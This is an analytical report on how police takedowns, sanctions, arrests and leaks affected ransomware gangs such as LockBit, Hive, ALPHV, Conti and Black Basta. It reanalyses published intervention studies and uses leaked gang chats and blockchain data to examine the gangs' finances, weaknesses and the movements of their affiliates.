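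LockBit's leader, who posted as LockBitSupp, had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The police set one of the timers to count down to the release of his identity, and he doubled the offer to $20 million. When the timer ran out, the police did not name him and only hinted that he had been talking to law enforcement. Many forum users were disappointed, but within an hour criminals on Telegram were spreading rumors that LockBit was an informer.

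LockBit was vulnerable before the operation. The two leading Russian-language crime forums, XSS and Exploit, had banned LockBitSupp, so he could not use them to reassure his affiliates when the police struck. One access broker had publicly accused him of not paying what he owed, and another, advertising access to a company's network, said he would not sell to anyone from LockBit. Trend Micro, which reported all this, was a partner in the operation, and the police published its analysis of LockBit's new software on the seized site, so it was not a neutral judge of the result.

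LockBitSupp had a new leak site running by 24 February, five days after losing the old one. He listed the FBI as its first victim but published only a long statement in his own defence. He then threatened to release data from Fulton County, Georgia, on 29 February, but deleted the entry that day. The county said nobody had paid. Experts told Krebs that LockBitSupp was probably bluffing and no longer had the data.

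LockBit's new leak site filled up quickly, but mostly with old victims, so the site alone would have made the operation look like a failure. Trend Micro checked 95 names posted there after the operation and found that over two-thirds came from earlier attacks. Some had recently appeared on other gangs' sites, mostly ALPHV's. Trend Micro could not date another 21. In its own records of blocked and detected infections, it found one small cluster in the first three weeks, a campaign aimed at South Korea in which one ransom demand was only $2,800.

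On 7 May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him. The United States also charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. The NCA said that day that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February, and that the remaining attackers were less skilled and did less harm.

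It also said that active affiliates had dropped to 69, from a list of 194. This comparison overstates the loss because the 194 included everyone identified up to February, and only 148 of them had ever built an attack. The fall from 148 is about 53%. Trend Micro also thought that several accounts on the list were the operators' own tests. Up to 114 of the 194 never received a ransom, even though joining had cost them thousands, which might discourage recruits.

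LockBit's low point lasted well over a year. In February 2025 Paul Foster, head of the NCA's cybercrime unit, told Computer Weekly that nobody had reported a LockBit attack in Britain for more than four months, and that the gang's newly launched version 4.0 had no visible effect there. But Greg Linares of the security company Huntress, speaking about LockBit more broadly, said in the same article that the gang had "put themselves back together again" and that Huntress was starting to see the new version in use. Later that year somebody leaked LockBit's database, which embarrassed the gang again.

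LockBit's real relaunch came in September 2025 with version 5.0. LockBitSupp was still in charge and now asked new affiliates for a deposit of only $500, according to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*. Check Point Research found that in the first quarter of 2026 LockBit was one of four gangs that together claimed 41% of all listed victims. Australian police were plainly wrong to say in 2024, in the Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals*, that the operation had damaged LockBit's credibility "beyond repair".

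But the recovery did not last. Davison reports that LockBit listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had dropped out of the ten most active groups by the third, when the total for all gangs set a record. The decline was uneven. LockBit posted 26 and 33 names in two consecutive weeks of June, then four to ten a week from early August, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). RansomLook's tracker, *Lockbit5*, had counted 336 posts since the relaunch, but only 18 in the 30 days to late August. Qilin, the market leader, averaged 122 a month in the third quarter. LockBit has padded its list before, so its high counts in 2026 are less certain than its low ones. A gang can invent victims but has no obvious reason to hide those who refuse to pay. No police action explains the fall, and the number of competing brands had grown to 117.

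### Servers or reputation?

Trend Micro argued in 2024 that Cronos worked because it damaged LockBit's brand, and that the gang would have recovered quickly from an ordinary seizure of servers. The three cases partly support this claim.

| | Hive | ALPHV | LockBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police action | January 2023 | December 2023 | February 2024 |
| Keys for victims | over 1,300 | tool offered to over 500 | over 2,500 |
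| Main site back after | never | 4 days | 5 days |
| Public campaign against its reputation | little | little | extensive |
| Later history | no return under that name | closed in March 2024 | relaunched September 2025, outside the top ten by late 2026 |

LockBit was weak for more than a year, which the loss of its servers cannot explain, because both it and ALPHV replaced their sites in four or five days. LockBit could not replace its affiliates as quickly after the police sent them personal messages. ALPHV's affiliates received a raise and no such message, and the gang was listing victims at its usual rate within weeks. This is the strongest comparison in favour of attacking reputation, because the gangs were similar, the operations were only ten weeks apart and both sets of affiliates could have moved to rivals.

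Hive is the only one of the three that never reopened, even though the police did not mock it or name its affiliates. The announcement alone may have done the damage. Affiliates learned that the FBI had read the control panel for seven months and that many victims had quietly received free keys, so they had been working for nothing. If so, the effects of deep access and a damaged reputation are hard to separate, because proof of the access destroys affiliates' trust. But the FBI had also been inside ALPHV for months, and ALPHV carried on, so access alone is not enough to close a group.

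The other explanation for Hive is that its leaders chose to start again under a new name, which was easy because they were anonymous. LockBitSupp had spent years building a personal reputation, and in May 2024 he was publicly identified and sanctioned. He had more to lose by giving up the name and less chance of hiding behind a new one. The LockBit brand may therefore have survived because the police had left its owner so few alternatives, which would make its survival a poor measure of how well the operation worked.

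Unmasking Khoroshev does not explain LockBit's first collapse. The NCA published its figures for the fall in attacks and affiliates on the day it named him, so the fall had already happened. The unmasking may help explain why LockBit stayed weak, since the accompanying sanctions made it legally risky for victims to pay, and affiliates earn nothing from victims who don't pay. Testing that would require records of what LockBit's victims paid before and after May 2024, which leak sites do not contain. The sanctions also did not remove Khoroshev, who was running the relaunch 16 months later.

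Affiliates who distrust their operator will leave sooner if a rival gang will take them. When there are many rivals, an attack on one gang's reputation therefore does more harm to that gang but less to ransomware as a whole. RansomHub, another gang, filled the gap that LockBit left, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*, and its affiliates were listing about 75 victims a month by the winter of 2024–25.

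Foster thinks no single measure caused LockBit's decline. He said the NCA could have targeted only the leader, targeted only the servers or only made arrests, but chose to do all three in sequence and explain each publicly. But LockBit had already been banned from forums and left debts unpaid before the police acted, and a gang with a better reputation might have kept more of its affiliates after the same operation.

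## How often does an intervention end a ransomware group?

Hive, ALPHV and LockBit were among the most prominent gangs of their time, so their histories may not be typical. To find out what usually happens, Meurs and colleagues took 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024, and compared the dates with those of 29 interventions by police, governments, security companies and, in one case, activists. They judged that the group was still active at the time of 17 of the interventions. The group continued after eight of these, stopped after seven and rebranded after two.

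### Results by type

The researchers ran 670 Google searches, one for each combination of a group and a type of intervention, and checked the results against sanctions lists, interviews and another team's map of ransomware groups. They counted a group as stopped if it listed no victims after the intervention. Twelve of the 29 interventions came after the group had already stopped or changed its name, so the researchers could not test the effect of those interventions.

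| Intervention | Total | Too late to test | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryption keys | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and keys | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown, keys and arrest | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
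| All | 29 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Takedowns combined with arrests ended both groups that faced them, NetWalker and Ragnar Locker. Releasing decryption keys alone did not stop any group, perhaps because a gang can repair its software once a free key appears. Sanctions were the slowest measure, coming on average 727 days after a group's first listed victim and 222 days after its leak site had closed.

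The figure of seven stops is too high. The table attributes one of them to sanctions, but the dates in the paper's appendix show that all five sanctions came after the group's last victim. Egregor accounts for two more of the seven, because police arrested its affiliates and took down its site within a week and the table counts each action separately.

The evidence for takedowns used alone is especially thin. Four groups faced a takedown and no other intervention, and two of them stopped. Trigona continued, so the groups that stopped were two of Egregor, REvil and DarkSide. That means at least one was REvil or DarkSide, and neither is clear evidence that a takedown works. REvil had listed its last victim five days before the takedown, and DarkSide moved to a new name and may have closed its own site.

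Excluding the sanction and the doubtful takedown, and counting Egregor once, leaves 14 interventions. Four of them ended a group: Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive. Eight did not, and two led the group to take a new name. Meurs and colleagues say that Hive and NetWalker may also have rebranded later. They treat Hive as closed because its operators said they had only sold their software to a gang called Hunters International, but their own list of rebrandings gives Hunters International as Hive's new name.

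The eight interventions that failed to stop a group involved only six groups, since LockBit and Cl0p each appear twice. But those six had listed 3,542 victims, 29% of the dataset. Müller and Yannikos (2026), in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, counted 27,629 posts by 325 groups up to March 2026. The 15 largest groups made over half of the posts, and the 190 smallest made under 5%. A success rate that gives every group equal weight is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks an intervention prevented.

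### Victims before and after

Press coverage made the findings sound stronger. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* credited Dutch police with disrupting about half of the groups they targeted, and reported that the survivors typically attacked fewer and less prominent victims. The Netherlands took part in only six of the 29 interventions, and the United States in 20. The claim about survivors is based on the nine comparisons below. The last column shows how long the data run after each intervention.

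| Group | Intervention | Victims before | Victims after | Period after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaddon | keys, January 2021 | 23 | 173 | 5 months |
| Cl0p | arrests, June 2021 | 66 | 464 | 33 months |
| REvil | keys, September 2021 | 312 | 5 | 1 month |
| Cl0p | freeze, July 2022 | 131 | 399 | 20 months |
| LockBit | arrest, June 2023 | 902 | 691 | 9 months |
| Trigona | takedown, October 2023 | 35 | 13 | 4 months |
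| ALPHV | takedown and keys, December 2023 | 687 | 64 | 11 weeks |
| Black Basta | keys, December 2023 | 382 | 42 | 9 weeks |
| LockBit | takedown, keys and arrest, February 2024 | 1,574 | 19 | 2 weeks |

The victim count fell in six cases and rose in three, but the periods compared are so unequal that the raw counts mean little. LockBit's count fell from 1,574 to 19, but the first figure covers its whole previous history and the second covers only 13 days. Between the June 2023 arrest and the February 2024 takedown, it listed 672 victims in 250 days, or 2.7 a day. In the 13 days after the takedown it listed 1.5 a day, and many of those were old victims. ALPHV's drop from 687 to 64 is also misleading, because the gang was back at its usual rate within weeks.

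Part of the growth in Avaddon's and Cl0p's victim counts also comes from comparing periods of unequal length. Systematic data collection began only on 4 December 2020, six weeks before Avaddon's victims got a free decryption tool. If all 23 victims recorded before the tool's release date from those six weeks, Avaddon's monthly rate roughly doubled, from 17 victims to 36, although the raw count rose about sevenfold. Avaddon later shut itself down.

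Cl0p was the target of two interventions, so its victim counts can be compared across three periods. It listed about 11 victims a month before June 2021, when Ukrainian police arrested six people, allegedly from its money-laundering side. The rate then fell to five a month until the freeze of July 2022, and rose to 20 a month afterwards. The first figure may include older victims that the researchers' first scan picked up, but the arrests may still have slowed Cl0p for a year, which can't be seen in the totals. The later growth fits Cl0p's switch to stealing data from many companies at once and is probably unrelated to the freeze.

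Meurs and colleagues found no significant change in the number of victims (p = 0.14), although they write in their abstract that groups that continued operating attacked fewer. They did report one significant change, a fall in the share of victims from technology-intensive sectors, but in their published figures the share rose in seven of the nine cases, from an average of about 20% to 23%.

### Would the groups have stopped anyway?

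Meurs and colleagues tested whether interventions work by comparing the seven stops in 17 cases with a rate of zero, and found a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). This is the wrong comparison, because a single stop is enough to disprove a rate of zero and groups often close without intervention. In the same dataset, five groups announced their own closure and two more stopped after internal disputes.

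Many ransomware groups are also short-lived. According to Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge*, the median group that emerged in the middle two quarters of 2025 lasted 4.9 months, while the median for groups that emerged a year earlier was 12.8 months. As a rough baseline, Rapid7's *Q2 2025 Ransomware Trends Analysis* counted 76 active groups in the first quarter of 2025, and 17 of them (22%) posted nothing in the second.

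At that rate, about four of every 17 groups would fall silent within a quarter without police intervention, and seven or more would do so about 6% of the time. The corrected count of four stops in 14 cases is close to what chance alone would produce, since nearly 40% of such samples would have four or more.

But the timing of the four stops is strong evidence that the interventions worked. The last recorded victims of Egregor, NetWalker and Hive date from the day police acted, and Ragnar Locker's from five days earlier. A group with a 22% chance of falling silent in a quarter has about a 2% chance of doing so in any given week, so four such coincidences in 14 cases would be very unlikely. A seizure removes the site itself, but ALPHV and LockBit opened new ones within days, and these four never did so under their old names.

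The baseline's main flaw probably makes police action look less effective than it is. Police tend to target groups with many victims, including many large companies, and such groups are presumably less likely to close on their own than the small ones that dominate Rapid7's count. A better test would compare similar groups with and without an intervention over the same months.

### Displacement

Meurs and colleagues describe displacement as minimal because only two of the 17 interventions led to a rebranding. That count excludes the eight interventions against groups that had already rebranded. With those included, ten of the 29 interventions involved a group that had rebranded or soon would. The researchers identified rebrandings from public reports, so a group that successfully hid its past would count as stopped. Security and police experts they interviewed believed that rebranding was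 common.

Later events support the experts. After police seized the BlackSuit gang's infrastructure, some reports said the gang was already rebranding as Chaos, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Law Enforcement Strikes BlackSuit (Royal) Ransomware, Seizing Funds and Infrastructure*. BlackSuit was a new name for Royal, which Meurs and colleagues list among the successors of Conti.

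A bigger gap is that the study did not track affiliates. If an affiliate leaves a closed gang for an established rival, the attacks continue even though nobody has rebranded. Leak sites name the gang and its victim, but seldom the person who broke in. In the terms that Smeets and colleagues use, the 2024 study measured effects on the gang but not on the wider ecosystem, where the evidence is much less encouraging. Analysts at Google Cloud report that LockBit, ALPHV, Black Basta and RansomHub disappeared or were badly weakened, through police action or internal conflict, and that Qilin and Akira then took their place, leading to the record number of listed victims in 2025.

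### Frequent small actions or rare large ones?

In Meurs and colleagues' data, combined operations ended four of the six groups they hit, all but ALPHV and LockBit. This count includes Egregor because it lost both affiliates and infrastructure within a week. The other eight interventions, each a single measure, ended none. These results do not support Meurs and colleagues' advice that police prefer frequent small interventions to a single large one. They also advise police to vary their methods so that gangs cannot prepare.

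If the type of operation made no difference, all four stops would fall among the six combined operations only about 1.5% of the time. That figure is suspect if the cases were regrouped after the outcomes were known, and the cases also differ in other ways. Police can combine several measures only when they know a lot about a gang, and that knowledge may contribute as much to the damage as the measures do. The classification of the operations is also debatable. Meurs and colleagues record arrests in the Hive operation, although the US attorney general announced none.

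The best argument for smaller actions is that they happen sooner. Takedowns used alone came an average of 197 days after a group's first listed victim, while combined operations came after 604 days. The groups hit by combined operations averaged 540 victims over 622 days, and at that pace 407 more days would mean about 350 more victims per group. An early takedown that reliably ended a group would spare most of them, but the study contains no clear case of a takedown ending a group by itself.

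The effect of frequent interventions remains untested. Cl0p and LockBit each survived two interventions while active, but these were 13 months apart for Cl0p and eight for LockBit, so neither case shows what monthly pressure would do. The study also could not detect whether an action against one gang frightened others, and frightening other gangs is one of the main reasons to act often and unpredictably.

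The 13 experts whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed were more doubtful about interventions than the researchers were. Nine thought takedowns were mainly symbolic. On arrests, six thought they had a significant impact, four said their value depended on the person's role, and three saw no effect or did not know. Meurs and colleagues suggest that police underrate their own work, as research on offline crime has found.

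In the corrected results, no takedown clearly ended a group without other measures, which partly supports the doubts about takedowns. It is less clear whether the role of the person arrested affects the outcome. Cl0p survived the arrest of suspected launderers and LockBit survived the arrest of an affiliate, but Egregor closed after police arrested affiliates. One security analyst predicted that groups would go quiet after an intervention and return within months. This could not be tested for LockBit because the data on it end two weeks after the police operation.

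Other writers also favour sustained pressure, though not necessarily through small actions. A Lawfare commentary praises Operation Endgame, a series of police operations against services that many criminals share, for hitting several kinds of supplier in one month. Those operations were both frequent and large, which suggests that police with enough staff can do both. The University of Twente, summarising Meurs's doctoral thesis in January 2025, also advised combining different interventions with rapid action and said that no single type of intervention was significantly better than the others.

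A later analysis, *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025), deals with the most serious statistical flaw. Meurs, who presented it in a talk at Cambridge while working for the Dutch police, followed the leak sites of 176 groups up to March 2025. He used a Cox model, which estimates how an event changes a site's chance of closing at any given moment, compared with other sites still online. He also modelled which groups were likely to face an intervention, because highly visible groups attract police sooner.

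Meurs found that police interventions and internal disputes both shortened the life of a leak site, most of all when a group suffered both. The abstract does not give the size of either effect, and a shorter-lived site does not necessarily mean fewer attacks, because a gang also closes its old site when it rebrands. The comparison with surviving groups makes this better evidence that interventions close brands than the 2024 test provides. Meurs also found it hard to predict which groups would have internal disputes.

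## What do leaked chats and databases reveal about the gangs' weak points?

Counts of listed victims can show when a gang stopped, but the best evidence of what worried its members at the time comes from inside the gang. Since 2022, leakers, most of them still unidentified, have published chats or databases from Conti, Black Basta, LockBit and the Silent Ransom Group, and in September 2026 a rival broke into Cl0p's leak site. The members were writing to each other, so they had little reason to invent unpaid bills, bungled attacks or a fear of arrest, though they did boast.

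### Who leaked what

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Conti gang announced its full support for the Russian government. Two days later a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began publishing more than 250,000 of the gang's internal messages, written between June 2020 and February 2022. Alex Holden, a Ukrainian-born security specialist, told Krebs on Security that the leaker was a Ukrainian security researcher, not a former affiliate. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) found that the Bitcoin addresses in the chats fitted known Conti payments. The leaked files said to contain members' names, photos and passport details are less reliable, because researchers could not tell whether somebody had altered them, according to Sophos' *GOLD ULRICK leaks reveal organizational structure and relationships*.

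On 11 February 2025 a Telegram user called ExploitWhispers published a year of Black Basta's chats, about 197,000 messages according to Intel 471's *Black Basta exposed*. The leaker claimed to be punishing the gang for attacking Russian banks, but Tologonov and Fokker's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* (2025) found no trace of such attacks and suggested the leaker might be an unhappy affiliate, a researcher or a competitor. The messages stop in September 2024, so they cannot explain what happened to the gang the following winter.

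Outsiders can check parts of the Black Basta archive against news reports. Armenian media reported that on 21 June 2024 police in Yerevan arrested a Russian wanted by the United States, and the gang's leader, known as GG or Tramp, sent no messages from 20 June to 3 July. Analyst1's *Anastasia Inside BlackBasta* (2025) uses a list of flights in the leak to place the suspect in Moscow on 23 June. But an Armenian newspaper quoted by Intel 471 reported that he walked out of court on 24 June, so at least one of the two dates is wrong.

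In May 2025 someone claiming to be from Prague hacked the panel through which LockBit's affiliates run their attacks and published its database, which covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. This leak is the easiest to verify because anyone can look up its payment addresses on the Bitcoin blockchain, as Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) did in *Inside LockBit*.

The Silent Ransom Group's chats appeared in early October 2026 and run from August 2025 to September 2026. The source gave no name or motive. Martin (2026) reports in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* that Chainalysis tied cryptocurrency addresses in the archive to known extortions by the group, but would not vouch for everything in it. The FBI had already warned that the group sent people posing as IT staff into victims' offices. Other parts of the archive are boasts, abandoned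 plans and violent fantasies.

Less is known about the Cl0p breach than the others. Davison reports that ShinyHunters, a rival extortion group, defaced Cl0p's leak site and claimed to have taken source code, internal logs and the private keys to Cl0p's Tor addresses. Those keys would let ShinyHunters run its own site at Cl0p's address, as the FBI did at ALPHV's. ShinyHunters reportedly demanded a public apology as well as money.

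### Wages, shares and earnings

Most of Conti's staff earned modest wages. A manager called Mango told Stern, the gang's boss, that his division's monthly payroll was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. That fits the $1,000 to $2,000 a month that Krebs on Security (2022) found for most employees. Negotiators earned 0.5% to 1% of each ransom. Managers fined coders for poor work and used the fines to fund an employee-of-the-month bonus, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022). Some recruits did not know they were working for criminals. Stern wrote that when a coder worked it out, the gang offered a raise, and he implied that most then stayed.

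Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti and estimated its expenses at $31.2 million, including $21.9 million in wages. The wage figure may be too high. It averages about $1.1 million a month over the 20 months of chats, more than seven times the payroll of Mango's division. Either other divisions cost far more, or the addresses where employees were paid also received other money, such as shares of ransoms. The ransom figure is certainly too low, since Chainalysis traced $180 million to Conti in 2021 alone, though much of that would have gone to affiliates.

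Gray and colleagues also used the leaked addresses to find a possible chokepoint on the victims' side. Two sources, the American exchange Gemini and an unidentified cluster of addresses, supplied over 90% of the ransom money they traced. This share is partly a product of their method, because they counted a suspected payment only if nearly all the money came from a low-risk exchange or from that same cluster. Among payments already confirmed by other means, the two sources still supplied about 70%. Cable and colleagues later concluded that the cluster probably belonged to a negotiator who paid ransoms for many victims.

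LockBit's affiliates earned only commission, and most of them earned nothing. The gang's administrators had labelled 62 of the panel's 75 accounts "newbie" and five "verified". Recruits could join for $777. Only 12 of the panel's 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for collecting that fee had received money, though some recruits may have paid in Monero, which is harder to trace.

The panel also held nearly 60,000 addresses for the operator's cut of ransoms, of which 19 ever received anything. Software presumably generated the addresses in bulk, so that ratio means little. Comparing the 19 payments with the database's 208 negotiation chats is more useful and gives a success rate of about 9%, although many of those chats contain no message from a victim and researchers seem to have visited some repeatedly. Even if a different affiliate had earned each of the 19 ransoms, three-quarters of the accounts would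 have earned nothing in Bitcoin. The NCA's figures from before the takedown also suggested that many affiliates earned nothing.

The operator did not earn much either. Its 19 addresses took in 4.96 bitcoin, worth about $517,000 at the price in late May 2025. Three payments that Castaño and colleagues could not match to any chat made up 87% of the total. The other 16 averaged about $4,300 each. Since the operator's cut was 19% to 20%, the corresponding ransoms averaged roughly $22,000. This suggests that LockBit depended on a few large payments, while its leak site still made it look like a gang with many affiliates.

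The Silent Ransom Group claimed far more, $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or an average of $7.7 million each, according to *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026). In one negotiation in the leaked chats, the gang mocked an offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero" and the price ended at $6 million, so the average is not implausible. But if the total is right, one small group took in about a quarter as much in half a year as Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs in 2025.

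### What access costs

Black Basta's chats include some of the prices gangs pay to get into victims' networks. It rented "loaders", programs that install other malware on a computer. One called IcedID cost about $4,000 a month. The seller of another, DarkGate, had 28 subscribers and wanted $1 million for a year of exclusive use. Black Basta chose to keep renting it alongside the other customers.

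The Silent Ransom Group's scarce resource was people. *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) describes callers and more technical attackers working together on a single target. The gang also needed "agents" in the United States who would walk into an office, and it recruited them through Telegram advertisements disguised as ordinary job offers. The apparent leader estimated that one recruit in ten was usable. Some took the money and vanished, and others lost their nerve at the door.

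### Mistakes and key people

The gangs were often badly run. Several times a week, Conti's technical staff asked managers for money to pay overdue bills for servers and web addresses. In September 2020 one of them reported that the gang had forgotten to renew a web address and had probably lost control of infected computers as a result. LockBit stored its affiliates' passwords unencrypted, and some were as weak as "Lockbit123". Several LockBit victims paid but still could not unlock their files. The affiliates blamed the victims or said other software had interrupted the encryption.

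Conti also depended on a few managers who controlled the money. Stern went silent in mid-January 2022, and wage problems followed. On 21 February, six days before the leak, the gang told staff that the boss was lying low, that it could not pay everyone, and that they should take two to three months off, according to The Intercept (2022).

Black Basta had a similar problem with programmers. Its main coder, YY, received 10% of every ransom. When GG wanted new ransomware, he offered the job to the developer of Pikabot, a loader, for 5% and a $100,000 bonus after the first victim. GG complained that this man was not as good as the coder behind Qakbot, the malware network the gang had previously used to get into many companies, but he had few alternatives.

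### What the gangs treated as costly

The chats are most useful where members gave something up to avoid a danger, because actions are better evidence of fear than complaints. By that standard, sanctions rank first among the gangs' fears. In 2024 Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American hospital chain, and found that its encryption had gone wrong. GG and Tinker, a negotiator who had also worked for Conti, recalled how sanctions had kept Conti's victims from paying in 2022. Hoping to escape sanctions and American retaliation against their servers, they decided to hand over the decryption key and demand money only for the stolen patient data. They may have given up little, since the key did not work properly anyway.

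Their memory of 2022 matters because the official sanctions on Conti's members date only from February 2023. The gang was hurt earlier, after it declared support for Russia. Western countries were imposing sanctions on Russia, so paying Conti could look like breaking them. The security company AdvIntel reported that many victims were not allowed to pay and that others preferred to accept their losses, according to SecurityWeek's *Conti Ransomware Operation Shut Down After Brand Becomes Toxic*. Counting from the official date, as Meurs and colleagues did, therefore makes the effect of sanctions on Conti look later and weaker than it was.

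Gang members also feared exposure. After the Ascension attack, Black Basta replaced its SIM cards, VPNs and servers. GG kept the new ransomware secret even from YY, so that researchers could not connect it with the old brand. GG was less worried about prison. He told a colleague that friends in very high places had got him out of Armenia, and the colleague thought an Interpol notice carried little risk of arrest in Dubai, where both had reportedly bought property. For people like them, exposure threatens the brand and foreign travel more than their liberty.

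By the gangs' own accounts, losing a supplier delayed them for weeks or months. Conti needed several weeks to rebuild after the US National Security Agency sabotaged the Trickbot network in September 2020. In April 2024 GG said that developing Pikabot to replace Qakbot had taken a year. He was exaggerating, since police had disrupted Qakbot only eight months earlier, in August 2023, but eight months is still a long time for a gang to rent substitutes.

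In the chats, distrust appears mostly as a routine problem. Mango wrote that affiliates became nervous when the gang left victims unanswered for half a day. The Silent Ransom Group discussed tracking its own agents in case they stole from it or went to the FBI. One of its negotiations also shows distrust of one gang spreading to another. A law firm had authorised a payment of $1 million but wanted proof that the group would destroy every copy of the firm's files. It cited police evidence that LockBit, an unrelated gang, had kept data it was paid to delete. The firm was still willing to pay.

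Security companies have often overestimated how much exposing a gang's tools and methods would hurt it. NCC Group's *Conti-nuation* reports that Conti's attackers carried on as usual after their source code leaked, and Rapid7 (2022) found the payment portal still running. Intel 471 argues that the security lapse made affiliates lose confidence in Conti, which is plausible, but the published chats end too soon after the leak to confirm it.

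### Do leaks stop gangs?

| | Conti | Black Basta | LockBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble before the leak | boss silent, wages short, staff sent on leave | failed decryption, leader's arrest, members leaving | police operation, most affiliates gone |
| Leak | February 2022 | February 2025 | May 2025 |
| What followed | over 70 victims listed in March, closed in May | inactive by March | relaunched in September |

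Conti repeatedly survived exposure. In August 2021 an unhappy affiliate published its training materials and the addresses of some of its servers, and three months later Conti listed 95 victims, its highest monthly total that year. The count rose again after the larger leak of February 2022. Sophos' *GOLD ULRICK Continues Conti Operations Despite Public Disclosures* gives an average of 43 victims a month for 2021, and SecurityWeek reports more than 70 for March 2022. A gang member posted that the leak had done little harm.

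The number of victims Conti listed in March is poor evidence that the gang was doing well. If fear of sanctions stopped victims from paying, the list of those who refused would have grown while income fell. Some of those victims had probably been attacked before the leak, since gangs name victims only after talks fail. A Conti member claimed on a forum that half the gang's victims paid, and that they paid an average of 700,000 (presumably dollars), but the member also recruited affiliates there and may have had reason to exaggerate. Listings then declined, and on 19 May Conti shut its negotiation service.

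The leak was not the only cause of Conti's decline. The gang was already short of money and leadership, and its declaration of support for Russia both provoked the leak and made victims afraid to pay. The declaration and the leak came only two days apart, so their effects can't be separated by timing. AdvIntel, which said it had sources inside the gang, considered the lost ransoms the main cause.

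Black Basta was in worse shape when its chats leaked. By mid-2024 its leader, GG, had told colleagues that he had squeezed everything he could out of the brand, and he had asked his team for five possible new names. Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts* reports that the security firm PRODAFT described internal conflict, members leaving for a rival, and operators taking ransoms without supplying working decryptors. When Intel 471 analysed the leak, it had recorded only eight victims in 2025, compared with at least 165 organisations attacked in 2022. Barracuda's *Lessons from Black Basta’s collapse* (2026) dates the gang's end to March 2025. The leak probably finished off a brand that GG had already planned to abandon. Tologonov and Fokker think the exposed contacts, tools and habits will make a fresh start hard to disguise, so the leak may have done more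 damage to the successor.

LockBit relaunched four months after its leak, and none of the three cases shows a leak ending a gang that was otherwise doing well. Meurs later found that internal disputes shorten a leak site's life. This suggests one reason to be cautious about attributing a gang's closure to a leak, since a dispute can cause both.

Leaks may matter more for what other people do with them. In August 2022 the US government asked for information on five Conti members by their aliases, and the seven people sanctioned in February 2023 also appear in the chats. Investigators had been pursuing the Trickbot group for years, so they may have known most of this already. The 666 Bitcoin addresses in the leak helped Gray and colleagues raise the total of publicly known Conti and Ryuk payments from $17.1 million to $104.4 million.

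A leak can also make a gang's promise of silence harder to sell. Conti's chats, like the Silent Ransom Group's, exposed companies that had paid to keep their breaches secret. Coveware expects some gangs to respond by returning to simpler attacks with more predictable results. Its latest payment rates cover the third quarter of 2026, which ended just before the Silent Ransom Group leak, so they cannot show whether that leak had an effect.

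### Which gangs leak

Researchers see inside a gang only if somebody wanted to expose it or its security was poor. Conti offended a Ukrainian with access to its servers, Black Basta's members were quarrelling, and LockBit kept unencrypted passwords in a database that a stranger could copy. Better-run gangs presumably leak less, so the leaks may make the trade look more chaotic than it is. Qilin and Akira, which took over much of the market after 2024, are not among the five.

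Affiliates of the current leading gangs do make careless mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven unprotected servers linked to affiliates of two leading brands. The servers held the AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 copies of ransomware. Such finds show how individual attackers work, but not how an operator pays its staff or settles disputes.

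The two richest archives are not independent either, because GG was a Conti leader before he ran Black Basta, and Tinker negotiated for both. Much of what the leaks show about offices, salaried coders and the fear of sanctions may therefore describe only one circle of people in Moscow. LockBit's database is the main check on these archives, and it shows a different kind of business, with no sign of a payroll and many affiliates who never collected a ransom.

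## Where do affiliates go after a takedown?

Most affiliates seem to join another gang, often within weeks, and some start a small brand of their own. Leaked chats let researchers follow a few people, such as GG, from one gang to the next. Researchers have to recognise everyone else by their money, tools or victims, any of which can mislead.

### Recognising an attacker under a new name

Gray and colleagues found that Conti had immediately split the ransom between two wallets by an exact percentage at 17 of 32 known payment addresses. Researchers can trace each share separately. If the affiliate's shares of ransoms paid to two different brands end up in the same wallet, one person may have worked for both.

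Cable and colleagues compared brands in this way, using 1,013 addresses that had received $917 million. They scored each pair of ransoms by dividing the money both sent to the same destinations by the total, counting the shared amount once. If two $1 million ransoms each send $600,000 to the same wallet and the rest elsewhere, the score is about 0.43 (0.6 ÷ 1.4). Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Royal, Karakurt and Akira overlapped heavily, which fits earlier reports that Conti's members had moved on to the later names. ALPHV and LockBit overlapped only slightly, but the dataset held only 23 addresses for LockBit and at most 18 for ALPHV.

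A shared wallet may also belong to someone who serves both gangs. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont found in *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) that two older strains, Globe and Globev3, sent money to the same wallet. They could not tell whether the same people ran both strains or one launderer worked for two groups. A shared wallet is therefore good evidence that two brands are connected, but weaker evidence of how.

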